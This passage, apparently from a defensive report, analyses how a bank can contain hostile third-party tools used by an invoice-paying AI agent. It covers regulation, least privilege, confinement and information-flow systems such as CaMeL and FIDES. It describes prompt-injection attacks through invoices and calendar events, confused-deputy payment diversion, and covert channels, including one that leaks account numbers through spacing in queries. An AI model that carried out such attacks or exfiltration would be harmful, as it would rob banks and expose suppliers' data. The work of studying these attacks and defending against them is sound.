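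The framework also covers human approval, which a bank might use in place of a contract. A reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and time to reject what the agent proposes, and clicking a button may not be meaningful oversight. Suppose a clerk spends one minute on each of the invented bank's payments and sees only what the invoice reader extracted. The clerk could notice an odd amount but would have nothing to compare the account number with.

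### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has been binding on banks since January 2025. It covers digital and data services that a provider supplies on an ongoing basis, and its definition does not require payment. A bank must keep a register of its contracts for these services and set out each side's rights and obligations in writing. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the bank rights of access, inspection and audit, and provide for an orderly exit.

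An EU bank with the same three tools would have to put these terms into its contract with the screening firm, whereas an American bank may choose which ones to ask for. The free lookup would be a bigger problem because its author has no reason to grant a bank audit rights. A bank that relied on the lookup for an important function without a suitable contract would find that hard to defend, so it would probably have to pay a supplier or run its own copy. It is unclear whether the contract requirements cover the lookup, because the Act defines a provider as an "undertaking", which usually means someone carrying on a business, and a volunteer may not qualify.

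The invoice reader is software the bank runs, so the Act covers it mostly through the bank's duty to manage and test its own systems. The tests the Act lists include analyses of open-source software and, where feasible, reviews of source code. Whether or not the volunteer counts as a third party, this duty falls on the bank, which is able to do the work.

The UK's regime for critical third parties, whose detailed rules took effect in January 2025, places duties directly on suppliers. The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it, and the supplier must then meet resilience standards set by the financial regulators. Neither volunteer could plausibly qualify, and the screening firm would qualify only if a large part of the financial system depended on it. For all three tools, a UK bank's obligations come from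 separate rules on outsourcing and operational resilience.

EU authorities can also designate critical technology providers and oversee them directly. American regulators are moving in a similar direction for core providers, which run the accounts and data processing of many small banks. According to National Law Review's middle reading, a September 2026 statement commits three agencies to weighing a core provider's transparency, contract features and investment in technology when deciding how closely to examine it. These regimes cover suppliers that are too big for banks to do without. They have no obvious way to supervise a volunteer whose package is used inside hundreds of banks, even though that person could do comparable damage.

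### A shared certificate for suppliers

The FDIC wants to reduce the work banks duplicate when they each assess the same suppliers. Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026) describes a plan for an independent body, probably to be called BISDO, that would help certify whether suppliers meet federal guidelines on third-party risk. The FDIC is working on it with trade groups including the American Bankers Association and the Financial Technology Association.

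The plan addresses duplicated work. If 100 banks use the same screening firm, the firm has to answer 100 similar questionnaires, and each bank has to read the answers with whatever expertise it has. A single body could investigate the firm more thoroughly than any small bank could, and it could insist on information that the firm would refuse to give one customer. The September proposal encourages banks to draw on such standard-setting bodies.

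A certificate would not relieve a bank of responsibility. According to the National Law Review analysis that finds the proposal prescriptive, the plan does not appear to include a safe harbor, a rule that a bank has done enough if it relies on a certificate. The bank would still have to decide whether the supplier suits the job. A certifier might find that a firm protects its customers' data well without checking what happens when an agent pays invoices based on the firm's answers. And if the certifier misses a weakness, all 100 banks relying on its certificate may miss it too.

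Certification would do little for free tools, because a volunteer has nothing to gain from applying and may be unable to afford it. A firm's certificate also goes out of date as its software changes, so for agents' tools the certifier would need to examine how a supplier releases updates and tells customers about them.

### What a contract changes, and for whom

Suppose the invented bank replaced the volunteer's invoice reader with one bought under contract from a company. The company has 200 customers who each pay $50,000 a year for the product, a total of $10 million. If it used the reader to divert a day's payments from the bank, it would gain about $2 million but would probably lose its customers and face prosecution. The bank can therefore conclude, without knowing anything about the managers' characters, that the company would be worse off for stealing.

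The best reason to reject premise 3 as it stands is that a contract with an established business can prevent losses as well as pay for them, because the business has more to lose than it could steal. Liability also discourages carelessness, since a company that has to pay for wrong account numbers will spend more on testing than one that doesn't.

The calculation differs for each person who can change the company's software. To an employee who earns $150,000 a year, $2 million is more than 13 years' pay. The contract doesn't bind the employee, though it can require the company to check its staff's backgrounds and have a second person approve each change. A thief who has stolen the employee's password has no job or customers to lose. The bank then depends on the company's security, which the contract can specify and an auditor can test, and on the company's promise to report a break-in. These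 help only if the company keeps the thief out or notices the break-in.

Compensation may also cover only a small part of a loss. Suppliers commonly limit their liability, often to about a year's fees. With such a limit, the company would owe the bank $50,000 for a loss of $2 million, or 2.5%. To recover the full loss, the bank would have to negotiate a limit 40 times the annual fee, and the company would probably charge for it or refuse. The 2023 guidance advises banks to consider whether a limit is in proportion to the loss they might suffer. It also mentions insurance, including fidelity bonds, which cover dishonest acts, but American Banker warns that standard policies have significant gaps in their cover for AI.

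A bank can't investigate, sue or warn an anonymous author. Knowing the author's name isn't enough either. The developer of postmark-mcp used a real name and still published the version that copied customers' email. Unlike the company in the example, a volunteer usually doesn't have a business worth more than they could gain by stealing, or enough assets to pay a claim.

A bank that wants to keep the volunteer's code can sometimes get part of this protection by paying a company to maintain and support the package. The company would review each new version before passing it on and would be liable for its own failures. The bank would then rely on the company to catch a hostile change by the volunteer, which is more reasonable to expect of a firm with reviewers and insurance. But the reader would still supply the account number for every payment, and the bank could claim for a wrong number only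 after the money had gone.

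## Least privilege and the authority a tool is given

A bank can limit how much money leaves before anyone discovers a wrong account number, even if it knows nothing about the tool's author. It can do this by withholding access the tool doesn't need and restricting the payments its agent can make. According to premise 4, these limits must still allow what the tool's job requires, so the protection they give depends on the job and on whether the bank has correctly worked out what each tool can cause to happen.

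### Permission and authority

A permission lets a program perform a particular operation, such as reading one file. Authority is everything the program can cause to happen, directly or through others. In an online discussion, Karp (2026) gave the example of a service that updates a database when called. The caller has permission only to call the service, but has the authority to update the database. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) traces the distinction to the thesis of Mark Miller, one of its co-authors.

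The invented bank's invoice reader has no permission to pay anyone, but the agent pays the account number that the reader returns, so the reader has authority over about $2 million of payments a day. An auditor who ranked the four tools by permissions would put the reader near the bottom.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires, so that an accident or error does less damage. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro restated the principle in terms of authority. They stress that the least authority must still be adequate, in the right amount and at the right time, which is close to premise 4.

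Most organisations grant tools far more authority than they need. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, which found that users and programs exercised only 1% of their permissions. They also warn that authority is hard to measure. A system that issues credentials can count the ones it has issued, but not an old password stored in a tool or a token that a server has kept.

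### Hardy's confused deputy

The attack in which the agent pays a thief on a tool author's behalf has a precedent from the 1970s. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers ran the company's compiler and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The company also wanted the compiler to record statistics in a file in its own directory, so it let the compiler write to any file there, and the directory also contained the company's billing records.

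One customer named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy points out that the code for writing the output was correct until the company gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file.

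The invented agent is in the same position, because it has the bank's payment credential but takes the account number from the invoice reader. The invoice reader's author can't make payments from the bank's account but can name the account the agent pays, just as Tymshare's customer could name a file.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a longer sequence of steps that leads to the same result. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent but doesn't pass on the read-only restriction. The finance agent's tool has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can verify the caller's identity but can't detect that the request began in a stranger's email.

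Checking the user's permissions would not be enough. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack as one in which the agent can access something that the user who started the task cannot. A check based on this definition would stop an employee from using an agent to look up everyone's salary, but it would not stop the invoice attack, because the clerk who starts the agent is allowed to pay suppliers and the false account number comes from someone else.

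The problem is worst when one broad credential covers many tools. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding agent that connects to GitHub with an older type of access token. The agent needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one project, but the token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can access. If the invented bank used a single login for its invoice folder, supplier records and payments, its systems would receive the same credential whether the agent was opening a PDF or sending $25,000.

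Tymshare first added a command for choosing between the compiler's two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove the holder's right to a given object. Under that system, the customer would have had to supply a ticket for the output file, and had none for the billing file.

A bank can approximate this by having the agent give the payment tool a supplier's reference, which the tool looks up in the bank's supplier records. A supplier the bank has never paid has no entry yet, so the bank still needs a way to create one.

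### Narrower credentials

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists manipulation of an agent and theft of its credential as separate threats. Narrower credentials protect more against theft than against manipulation.

The bank can start by issuing a separate credential for each tool and each task. The credential for opening invoices would work only on the invoice folder, and the credential for paying Harrow Paper Ltd would allow a single payment of $4,800 to Harrow's recorded account. Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* recommends giving an agent its own identity with only the permissions its tasks need. Separate credentials help less if one system stores them all. OpenCode, a platform for coding agents, kept customers' keys to AI models in a central service so that teams could share access. In October 2026 an intruder got into an old system that OpenCode was shutting down, and may have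 obtained keys belonging to 1.4% of the service's users. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) passes on advice to use a separate key for each project and set a spending limit on each.

The bank can also make credentials expire quickly. Klue, a market-research platform, created a credential for a limited pilot project in 2022. In June 2026 attackers used it to reach customers' data and obtained tokens that Klue held for many of its customers, according to Help Net Security's *LastPass customer data exposed through Klue supply chain attack* (2026). A credential that expired with the pilot would have been useless to them. But expiry does little against a manipulated agent, because a payment takes seconds and the agent makes it while its credential is valid. Parkinson and colleagues make the same point about disclosing data, and recommend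 approval for each use of any authority whose misuse can't be undone.

Read-only access stops a tool from changing anything directly, and all three of the invented bank's outside tools can work with it. But a read-only tool can still leak what it reads or return a false account number.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025 attackers made large-scale use of OAuth tokens that companies had given to Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software maker Salesloft. The tokens connected Drift to the companies' own systems, mainly the customer database Salesforce. Anyone who had a token could use the access the company had granted.

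Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported Google's investigation in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. Between 8 and 18 August, the attackers used stolen tokens to export large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce systems. They then searched the data for passwords and access keys to other services. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens. Google later found that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and had read mail in a very small number of accounts.

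Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes Salesloft's finding that the attackers had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud systems and obtained the customers' tokens. CyberScoop reported that during their access to the GitHub account, they downloaded files from several code repositories and added a guest user.

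The attackers didn't have to mislead Drift's language model. Salesloft was not hostile to its customers, but it lost control of its systems, and each customer's loss then depended on what that customer's token allowed. Okta, an identity-management company, had restricted its Salesforce system to known network addresses, so the stolen token didn't work from the attackers' machines, according to Petri's *Why OAuth Blind Spots Keep Putting SaaS Supply Chains at Risk*. The email connection also limited the attackers to the mail accounts that a customer had connected to Drift.

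A company may not know it has given such access. In 2026 attackers took over the Google account of an employee at Vercel, a cloud-hosting company, through Context.ai, an AI tool the employee used. They then used the account to enter some of Vercel's internal systems. Context.ai said Vercel was not its customer, according to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026).

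### JPMorganChase's letter to its suppliers

Four months before the Drift thefts, JPMorganChase's chief information security officer warned about such connections in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025). By then, the attackers already had access to Salesloft's GitHub account. Banks used to put separate layers, such as websites and programming interfaces, between outside services and their internal systems. Opet argued that suppliers now use OAuth and similar standards to connect their software directly to a bank's sensitive data, often unchecked, so that a single token both identifies the supplier and grants it access.

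Opet's example was an AI service that organises calendars and has read-only access to a company's email. If someone compromised the service, they could read confidential messages. JPMorganChase's suppliers had suffered a number of incidents in the previous three years, and the bank had cut off some of those suppliers while it dealt with the problem. Opet didn't name the suppliers or give figures, so the letter is better evidence of what worried a large bank than of how often such breaches happen.

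The letter urged customers to reject these connections until suppliers offered something better. The alternatives it mentioned included running the supplier's software on the customer's own systems and keeping data encrypted while a supplier processes it. A small bank has less power than JPMorganChase to refuse a supplier's standard terms.

The invented bank has mostly avoided the problem. It runs the invoice reader itself, and its agent queries the registry lookup and the screening service, so neither service has a token for the bank's systems. A thief who broke into the screening firm could learn suppliers' names and falsify answers, but would find no credential for the $40 million account. The bank would lose this protection if it let the firm connect directly to its payment system to save the agent a step.

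### Limits on the payments themselves

To limit what a manipulated agent can do, the bank has to check the details of each payment. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and one from the payments company Stripe. All three let developers choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether the amount or account in a particular call is allowed.

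Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with a simulated shop. The test supplied a compromised model's request to change the shop's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain carried it out. The same request failed when it had to pass through ScopeGate first. ScopeGate is a small program with no language model. It refuses any tool not on its list, any account the operator has not approved, and any amount above a ceiling. For payments and similar actions, it can also require a unique key, which makes it harder to repeat the same request.

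ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and all 29 unauthorised requests from an AI attacker that could read the reasons for earlier refusals. It also allowed all ten legitimate requests, but ten is too few to show that it rarely refuses them wrongly. A program that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate requests would still have about a 6% chance of passing that test. An earlier version let through an amount with the special value "not a number", because it refused only amounts greater than the ceiling, and that value never counts as greater than anything.

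ScopeGate's ceiling applies to one call at a time. With a ceiling of $25,000 and no daily total, 1,600 calls would empty the invented bank's account, so the bank needs a daily cap as well. The list of approved accounts also has to come from somewhere other than the model. If the agent could add a supplier using details the invoice reader extracted, the reader's author could get a thief's account onto the list and then have the agent pay it.

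A second person's approval is therefore most useful when someone joins the list. Saltzer and Schroeder define a "prescript" in their glossary as a rule that must be followed before access, so that a person can judge whether it is needed. David Clark and David Wilson made such controls central to business computing in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military security was mainly about keeping secrets, whereas businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error in their records.

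Clark and Wilson had two main requirements. First, staff should change important data only through controlled programs that keep the records consistent. A payment program, for example, would reduce the bank's balance and the debt to the supplier by the same amount. Second, different people should carry out different parts of a process. In a purchase, one person approves the order, another records the delivery, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorises the payment. Someone who did all four could pay an invented company for goods that never existed.

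Nash and Poland later described a widely used product for protecting financial transactions. It separated duties sensibly but did not meet Clark and Wilson's formal rules. A bank can therefore separate duties without adopting the whole Clark-Wilson model.

The agent in the example reads the invoice, checks the supplier and requests the payment, so it combines duties that Clark and Wilson would separate. Dividing the work among several agents wouldn't restore the separation if they all relied on the invoice reader's output. A second model that compared the payment with the extracted account number would find a match even if that number was wrong. The approver needs information from another source, such as a call to the supplier on a phone number that didn't come from the invoice.

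### What the invented bank could still lose

Suppose the agent's credential gives access to the whole account and the bank sets no other limits. If a hostile tool author can make the agent send any payments the author chooses, the bank could lose all $40 million in a day.

The bank pays out about $2 million on an average day. A daily cap of $2.5 million leaves room for busy days and cuts the possible loss by a factor of 16. The bank then adds a list of known payees, each with a name and an account number. The agent may pay at most eight new payees a day, up to $25,000 each, and a person must approve each one. Even if that person wrongly approves all eight, only $200,000 a day can go to unknown accounts.

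| Limits in place | Possible loss if discovered after one day | Possible loss if discovered after two days |
|---|---|---|
| None: the credential covers the whole account | $40 million | $40 million |
| Daily cap | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| Daily cap and payee list: unknown accounts only | $200,000 | $400,000 |

The daily figures double if reconciliation, the comparison of payments made with payments owed, takes two days, except in the first row, where the account is already empty after one day. With the cap alone, the $40 million would last 16 days. Suppliers could take a month to complain about missing payments, so the bank can't rely on their complaints. The staff who reconcile the payments also have to use the bank's own records, because any false numbers from the invoice reader would match its own output.

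The bank cannot lower the $2.5 million cap much, because a cap of $1 million would leave half of an average day's invoices unpaid. It has more room to cut the allowance for new payees, because a new supplier can usually wait a day or two. A limit of four new payees a day at $10,000 each would reduce that allowance to $40,000. The bank could even reduce it to zero by having its staff make every first payment, but the staff would then have to catch the false account numbers themselves.

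An approved payee could take much more than a stranger could. If Harrow Paper were working with the invoice reader's author, the tool could report a $4,800 invoice as $480,000, and the payment would go to an approved account. With only the cap and the list, Harrow could receive up to $2.5 million in a day. The bank can prevent most of this by refusing to pay more than the amount on the matching purchase order. Harrow could then collect only for goods the bank had ordered, though it might bill for paper it never delivered. The bank would also know whom to pursue and could withhold later payments.

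Two loopholes would let a stranger receive as much as a known payee. The bank has to treat an existing supplier as new when its account number changes, or a thief could replace Harrow's number. If a new payee gets the ordinary limit after a day, a thief could get a shell company approved with a small invoice and collect far more than $25,000 the next day. The bank could instead keep the lower limit on new payees for several months.

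### The cost of narrow permissions

Someone has to set these limits and keep them up to date. A bank with 140 agents like the invented one, each with four tools, would have up to 560 sets of permissions to manage, before counting separate credentials for each task. If a limit is too tight, suppliers go unpaid and an engineer widens it, often in a hurry. Nobody has an equally urgent reason to narrow it again, which may help explain why so many permissions go unused.

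Models don't reliably choose a less powerful tool when it would be enough. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

An alternative is to start with few permissions and have the agent ask for more. Miller and colleagues warn that too many security dialogs would make a system unusable. People also tend to approve what they see. Parkinson and colleagues report that users of one vendor's coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been legitimate, but someone who says yes that often may stop reading them. Google Cloud says the main risk of human approval is that users trust the agent too much.

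The bank can reduce approval fatigue by asking for approval less often. A clerk who spends one minute on each of 400 payments needs six hours and 40 minutes, while spending 15 minutes on each of eight new payees takes two hours. Fifteen minutes is also long enough to phone the supplier.

Parkinson and colleagues propose giving the agent a budget for permissions so that it asks for less authority. The agent starts with a small set of permissions. Each extra permission uses up part of the budget for every minute the agent holds it, and expires after a set time. They suggest a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration.

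The price rises as a session comes closer to combining three things: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to change or send something. The system multiplies the price by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of the three that the session has, so the multiplier is 1.5 for one and 3 for two. It refuses any request that would add the third. In a simulated coding task, an agent that requested write access only when it needed it spent 93 units. Requesting read and write access for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240. Parkinson and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the idea and have not tested whether real models would respond to the prices.

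Under Parkinson and colleagues' rule, the invented agent could not run as designed, because it reads strangers' invoices, has access to suppliers' payment details and sends money, all in one session. They would require either the owner's approval for each use, which would bring back the 400 daily checks, or a trusted step that passes cleaned-up data between sessions. The first session could read the invoice and pass on only a supplier reference, an amount and a due date, and the second could make the payment. Those three fields would have no room for planted instructions, but they could still carry a false amount.

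## Containing a tool that turns hostile

Containment means limits that the bank enforces from outside a tool on what the tool can reach, send or change. These limits have to work even if the author wrote the tool to get around them. Payment limits cap the money a hostile tool can divert, but they don't protect the bank's data. The invoice reader could copy every supplier's bank details to its author without diverting any money. Premise 4 still applies, because even a contained invoice reader has to report the contents of the invoices.

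### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run someone else's program on private data without the data leaking to the program's owner. He assumed that an operating system could stop a program from opening files it had no right to, but the program might still do its job badly or leak the data. Lampson knew of no general technical remedy for bad work except certifying the program, but he noted that wrong output at least leaves the customer with evidence, which a leak generally does not.

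In the invented bank, the program is the invoice reader and its owner is the volunteer who wrote it. The reader could store what it has read until the volunteer next calls it, write it to a file the volunteer can open, or send it in a message. Lampson also listed subtler leaks. A program whose owner charges for each use could encode data in the bill, with $4.17 meaning one supplier and $4.18 another. It could also alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and a second program on the same machine could read the pattern from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called this a covert channel, meaning one not intended to carry information.

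Under Lampson's rules, a confined program keeps no memory between calls. It may call another program only if that program is also confined or the customer trusts it. The customer must trust the operating system, because nothing can confine it. The customer must also control what information the program can put into its bill and into covert channels, for example by fixing the price in advance or slowing the program to a steady pace. Because this can be expensive, Lampson suggested that some customers might accept a small leak and limit its rate. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who concluded that closing covert channels would reduce performance unreasonably, while closing the other channels would reduce it little.

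Even a slow leak can matter. Suppose the invoice reader has no internet connection, but its author also runs the registry lookup. The agent copies the company's name from the invoice reader's output into its registry query. By putting one space or two between "Harrow" and "Paper", the invoice reader sends its author one bit of information. At 400 invoices a day, that is 400 bits. A 16-digit account number takes 54 bits, so the author could collect seven of them daily. The host could standardise the spacing, but the tool could use capital letters or punctuation instead.

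### Isolating the invoice reader

The NSA's May 2026 guidance on MCP advises organisations to treat every tool call as potentially high-risk and to isolate each tool with the operating system's security features. On Linux, for example, SELinux can restrict which files a program can open, and seccomp can restrict which system calls it can make.

A local MCP server typically starts with much more access. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) notes it usually has the same privileges as the user who started the host. An invoice reader can therefore usually open the supplier records if the clerk who started the host can. The coalition, an industry group whose contributors include staff from Anthropic, Google and IBM, wants every server that opens files, runs commands or connects to a network to run in a sandbox.

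The coalition also warns against relying on containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Containers on one machine share the core of its operating system, so a flaw in that core can let a program escape its container. It suggests stronger options such as gVisor, which puts an extra layer between the program and the core, and Kata Containers, which gives each container its own small virtual machine.

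The invented bank could start a fresh copy of the invoice reader for each invoice, give it one PDF, collect the answer and delete the copy. A hostile reader then couldn't steal the payment credential or read yesterday's invoices. Deleting the copy also enforces Lampson's rule about memory. A reader designed to process its first 10,000 invoices correctly and then attack would fail, because no copy would process a second invoice. But a reader could still be designed to attack when given an invoice dated after 1 March 2027, since the date is in the PDF.

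The reader needs no outgoing connections, so the bank can block them all. For components that do need some, the NSA recommends a filtering proxy, a program that all outgoing traffic must pass through and that allows only specific addresses and types of request. If the agent followed hidden instructions in an invoice and tried to post supplier records to a stranger's website, the proxy would block the connection. It would also stop a skill such as money-radar from downloading new instructions.

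However, the proxy has to let queries through to the registry lookup, and a query can carry stolen data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the same weakness in sandboxes that permit email, where an attacker can have the agent send the data in a plausible message.

### Checks between tools

The NSA recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data. Tools for public data, such as weather reports, can share a zone. Tools that handle financial information belong in a separate zone with explicit access controls. In the invented bank, the invoice reader receives whole invoices but cannot send them out, while the registry lookup can send data out but should receive only company names. Both tools still exchange data with the agent, so the host has to check what passes between them.

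The NSA recommends checking the input before each call against a schema, an expected range and the purpose of the call. It also advises against forwarding a value between components when its source is unclear. The invented bank's host could reject a company name that is over 100 characters long or contains an account number. For an existing supplier, a better option would be to take the name from the bank's own records, in a standard spelling. Neither the reader nor the model would then control what the lookup's author receives, and data could no longer leak through spacing.

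The NSA recommends treating the output of every call as untrusted, even when the organisation has vetted the tool. It suggests filters such as length limits, scans for forbidden words and searches for planted instructions. A tool's author can evade a word list by rephrasing, so restricting output to a narrow format is a stronger defence. In the registry lookup, for example, the agent needs to know only whether a company is active, so the host can reduce the answer to "yes" or "no", which leaves no room for an instruction.

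According to the Coalition for Secure AI, a tool that runs one prepared database query is safer than one that runs any query the model writes, and neither should depend on the model to enforce its limits. A bank may have to write many of the checks that enforce these limits itself, because the NSA considers proxies that can parse MCP traffic immature and advises caution with them.

### The lethal trifecta

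Tools that are safe separately can be dangerous together. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes one such combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can follow an instruction hidden in the untrusted content, read the private data and send it to the attacker. The Model Context Protocol project cites a demonstration in which researchers put the instruction in a Google Calendar event, using an agent that had a calendar server and a tool for running code.

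The project's maintainers conclude that the risk depends on the whole session, because users routinely combine tools from several servers. Suppose the invented bank's engineers approved its tools one at a time. The invoice reader's job is to bring in text from strangers. The tool for searching supplier records returns private data, but only to the agent. The registry lookup can accurately be labelled "read-only", but every query sends text to an outsider's machine. The engineers could reasonably approve each tool, but a session that used all three would have the whole trifecta.

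A host can respond by tracking what the agent has already done in the session. Once the agent has read untrusted content, the host can block any tool that could send data out, or require a person to approve its use. The permission budget that Parkinson and colleagues proposed relies on a similar rule.

Willison's trifecta describes data theft. A wrong payment needs only untrusted content and the power to pay, so removing private data from the session would not protect the $40 million. The bank can't remove the untrusted content either, because the agent's job is to process strangers' invoices.

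### Labels and fixed policies

A rule that blocks the whole session after one invoice would stop the agent from working. Information-flow control is more precise, because it tracks where each piece of data came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how to apply this older technique to agents.

Each piece of data carries a label that records whether it is trusted and who may read it. When the system combines data, the result is untrusted if any input was, and only people who could read every input may read it. For example, if Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

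Before each tool call, a policy engine compares the labels with fixed rules. The engine is ordinary software outside the model, so an attacker can't persuade it of anything. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

- A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if everything that led to it is trusted.
- A message may go out only if all its recipients may read everything in it.

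Language models make this kind of labelling difficult. A model may use anything in its context to produce its output, so the safe approach is to give each output the strictest label in the context. After an agent read one invoice labelled untrusted, all its later output would also be labelled untrusted, and it could no longer pay anybody. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the general problem "label explosion", because every piece of data ends up with every label.

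One solution is to keep untrusted text away from the model that plans. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting the work between a privileged model, which plans and calls tools, and a quarantined model, which reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

### CaMeL

Google DeepMind built a system called CaMeL on this pattern in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, considered it an exception to two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

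1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short Python program that fixes which tools the agent may call and in what order.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores each tool's result in a variable. The privileged model never sees the contents.
3. If the program needs a fact from a piece of text, the quarantined model extracts it.
4. The interpreter tracks the origin of every value and checks the policy before each tool call.

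If a call breaks the policy, the interpreter can block it or ask the user, according to TechSpot.

An instruction hidden in an invoice can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing the program before the agent opened the invoice. But the invoice can still affect which of the program's branches runs. If the program pays overdue invoices at once and holds the others, a false due date can trigger an early payment.

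CaMeL makes agents less capable. The privileged model has to write code that handles results it can't see, so the tool descriptions must specify the exact format of each result. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave 112 professional tasks to a team of agents. Protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points.

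### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues presented in 2025, lets the model plan as it goes. The model sees trusted tool results directly, and FIDES hides a result in a variable only if the result's label is stricter than that of the model's current context.

When the planning model needs information from a variable, it can open the variable or have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents in a restricted form, such as yes or no. Opening the variable makes the planning model's context untrusted, so the policy engine then blocks consequential actions. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, too little for a planted instruction, so a policy may let the planning model act on it.

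Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in AgentDojo using GPT-4o and counted 152 successful attacks against a basic agent. With FIDES, 21 attacks succeeded without policy checks and none succeeded with them. The policy checks also reduced successful attacks on the basic agent to zero, so hiding data mainly helps by letting the agent still do some work under those checks.

The zero result also depended on well-placed labels. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that at least one of AgentDojo's attacks uses. A bank doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use, so it would have to mark more of its data as untrusted, and its agent would probably complete fewer tasks.

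The loss was already large in AgentDojo's banking tasks, even when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Banking tasks completed without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| FIDES | 65.0% | 52.5% |

Part of the loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty working with hidden data. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, did much better. Across all AgentDojo tasks, FIDES with o1 and no policy checks performed only 6.3% worse than the basic agent.

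A better model can't remove the rest of the loss, because some of it is intentional. Many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, as an agent that pays invoices routinely does. Reading the file made the context untrusted, and the engine then blocked actions such as scheduling a transaction.

FIDES also makes extra calls to models, which take time and money. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that such overhead makes information-flow control less practical for agents that must respond quickly. The delay matters less to the invented bank, because an invoice can usually wait a few more seconds.

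### One invoice under these rules

Suppose the invented bank adopts a system like CaMeL. A clerk tells the agent to pay each invoice that matches a purchase order if the supplier is active and not under sanctions. The privileged model turns this trusted instruction into a program before the $4,800 invoice from Harrow Paper arrives.

The invoice reader returns a name, an amount, a due date and an account number. The bank's own code labels all four as untrusted. The tool must not choose the labels itself, because a hostile author would program it to label them "trusted".

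The program sends the name to the registry lookup and the screening service. The bank's policy lets both services receive company names but not account numbers. But if the reader has hidden an account number in the name field, the label will still describe it as a name, so the host also has to check the format.

The next step is the payment. Costa and colleagues tested policies in AgentDojo that checked whether untrusted data had influenced the decision to call a tool, but did not check the values passed to it. Under such a policy, if the reader supplied a false account number, the program could send money to it. They note that a stricter policy can also require trusted values. The bank therefore chooses the stricter policy, and the program takes Harrow's account number from the bank's supplier records.

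The program finds Harrow's record by using the name from the reader, so under the standard rule the result inherits the name's untrusted label, and the engine would refuse every payment. The bank has to add an exception that upgrades the account number to trusted, which is called an endorsement, because the lookup can return only accounts that the bank has already approved. The bank could also endorse an amount that exactly matches the purchase order.

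The $4,800 matches, so the payment goes to Harrow's recorded account. Neither a thief's account number from the reader nor hidden text asking for a different payee would have changed that. But if the bank has 1,000 approved suppliers, the reader can still steer a payment to the wrong one by reporting that supplier's name and the amount of one of its open orders. The bank accepted that risk when it wrote the exceptions.

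### The 2026 successors

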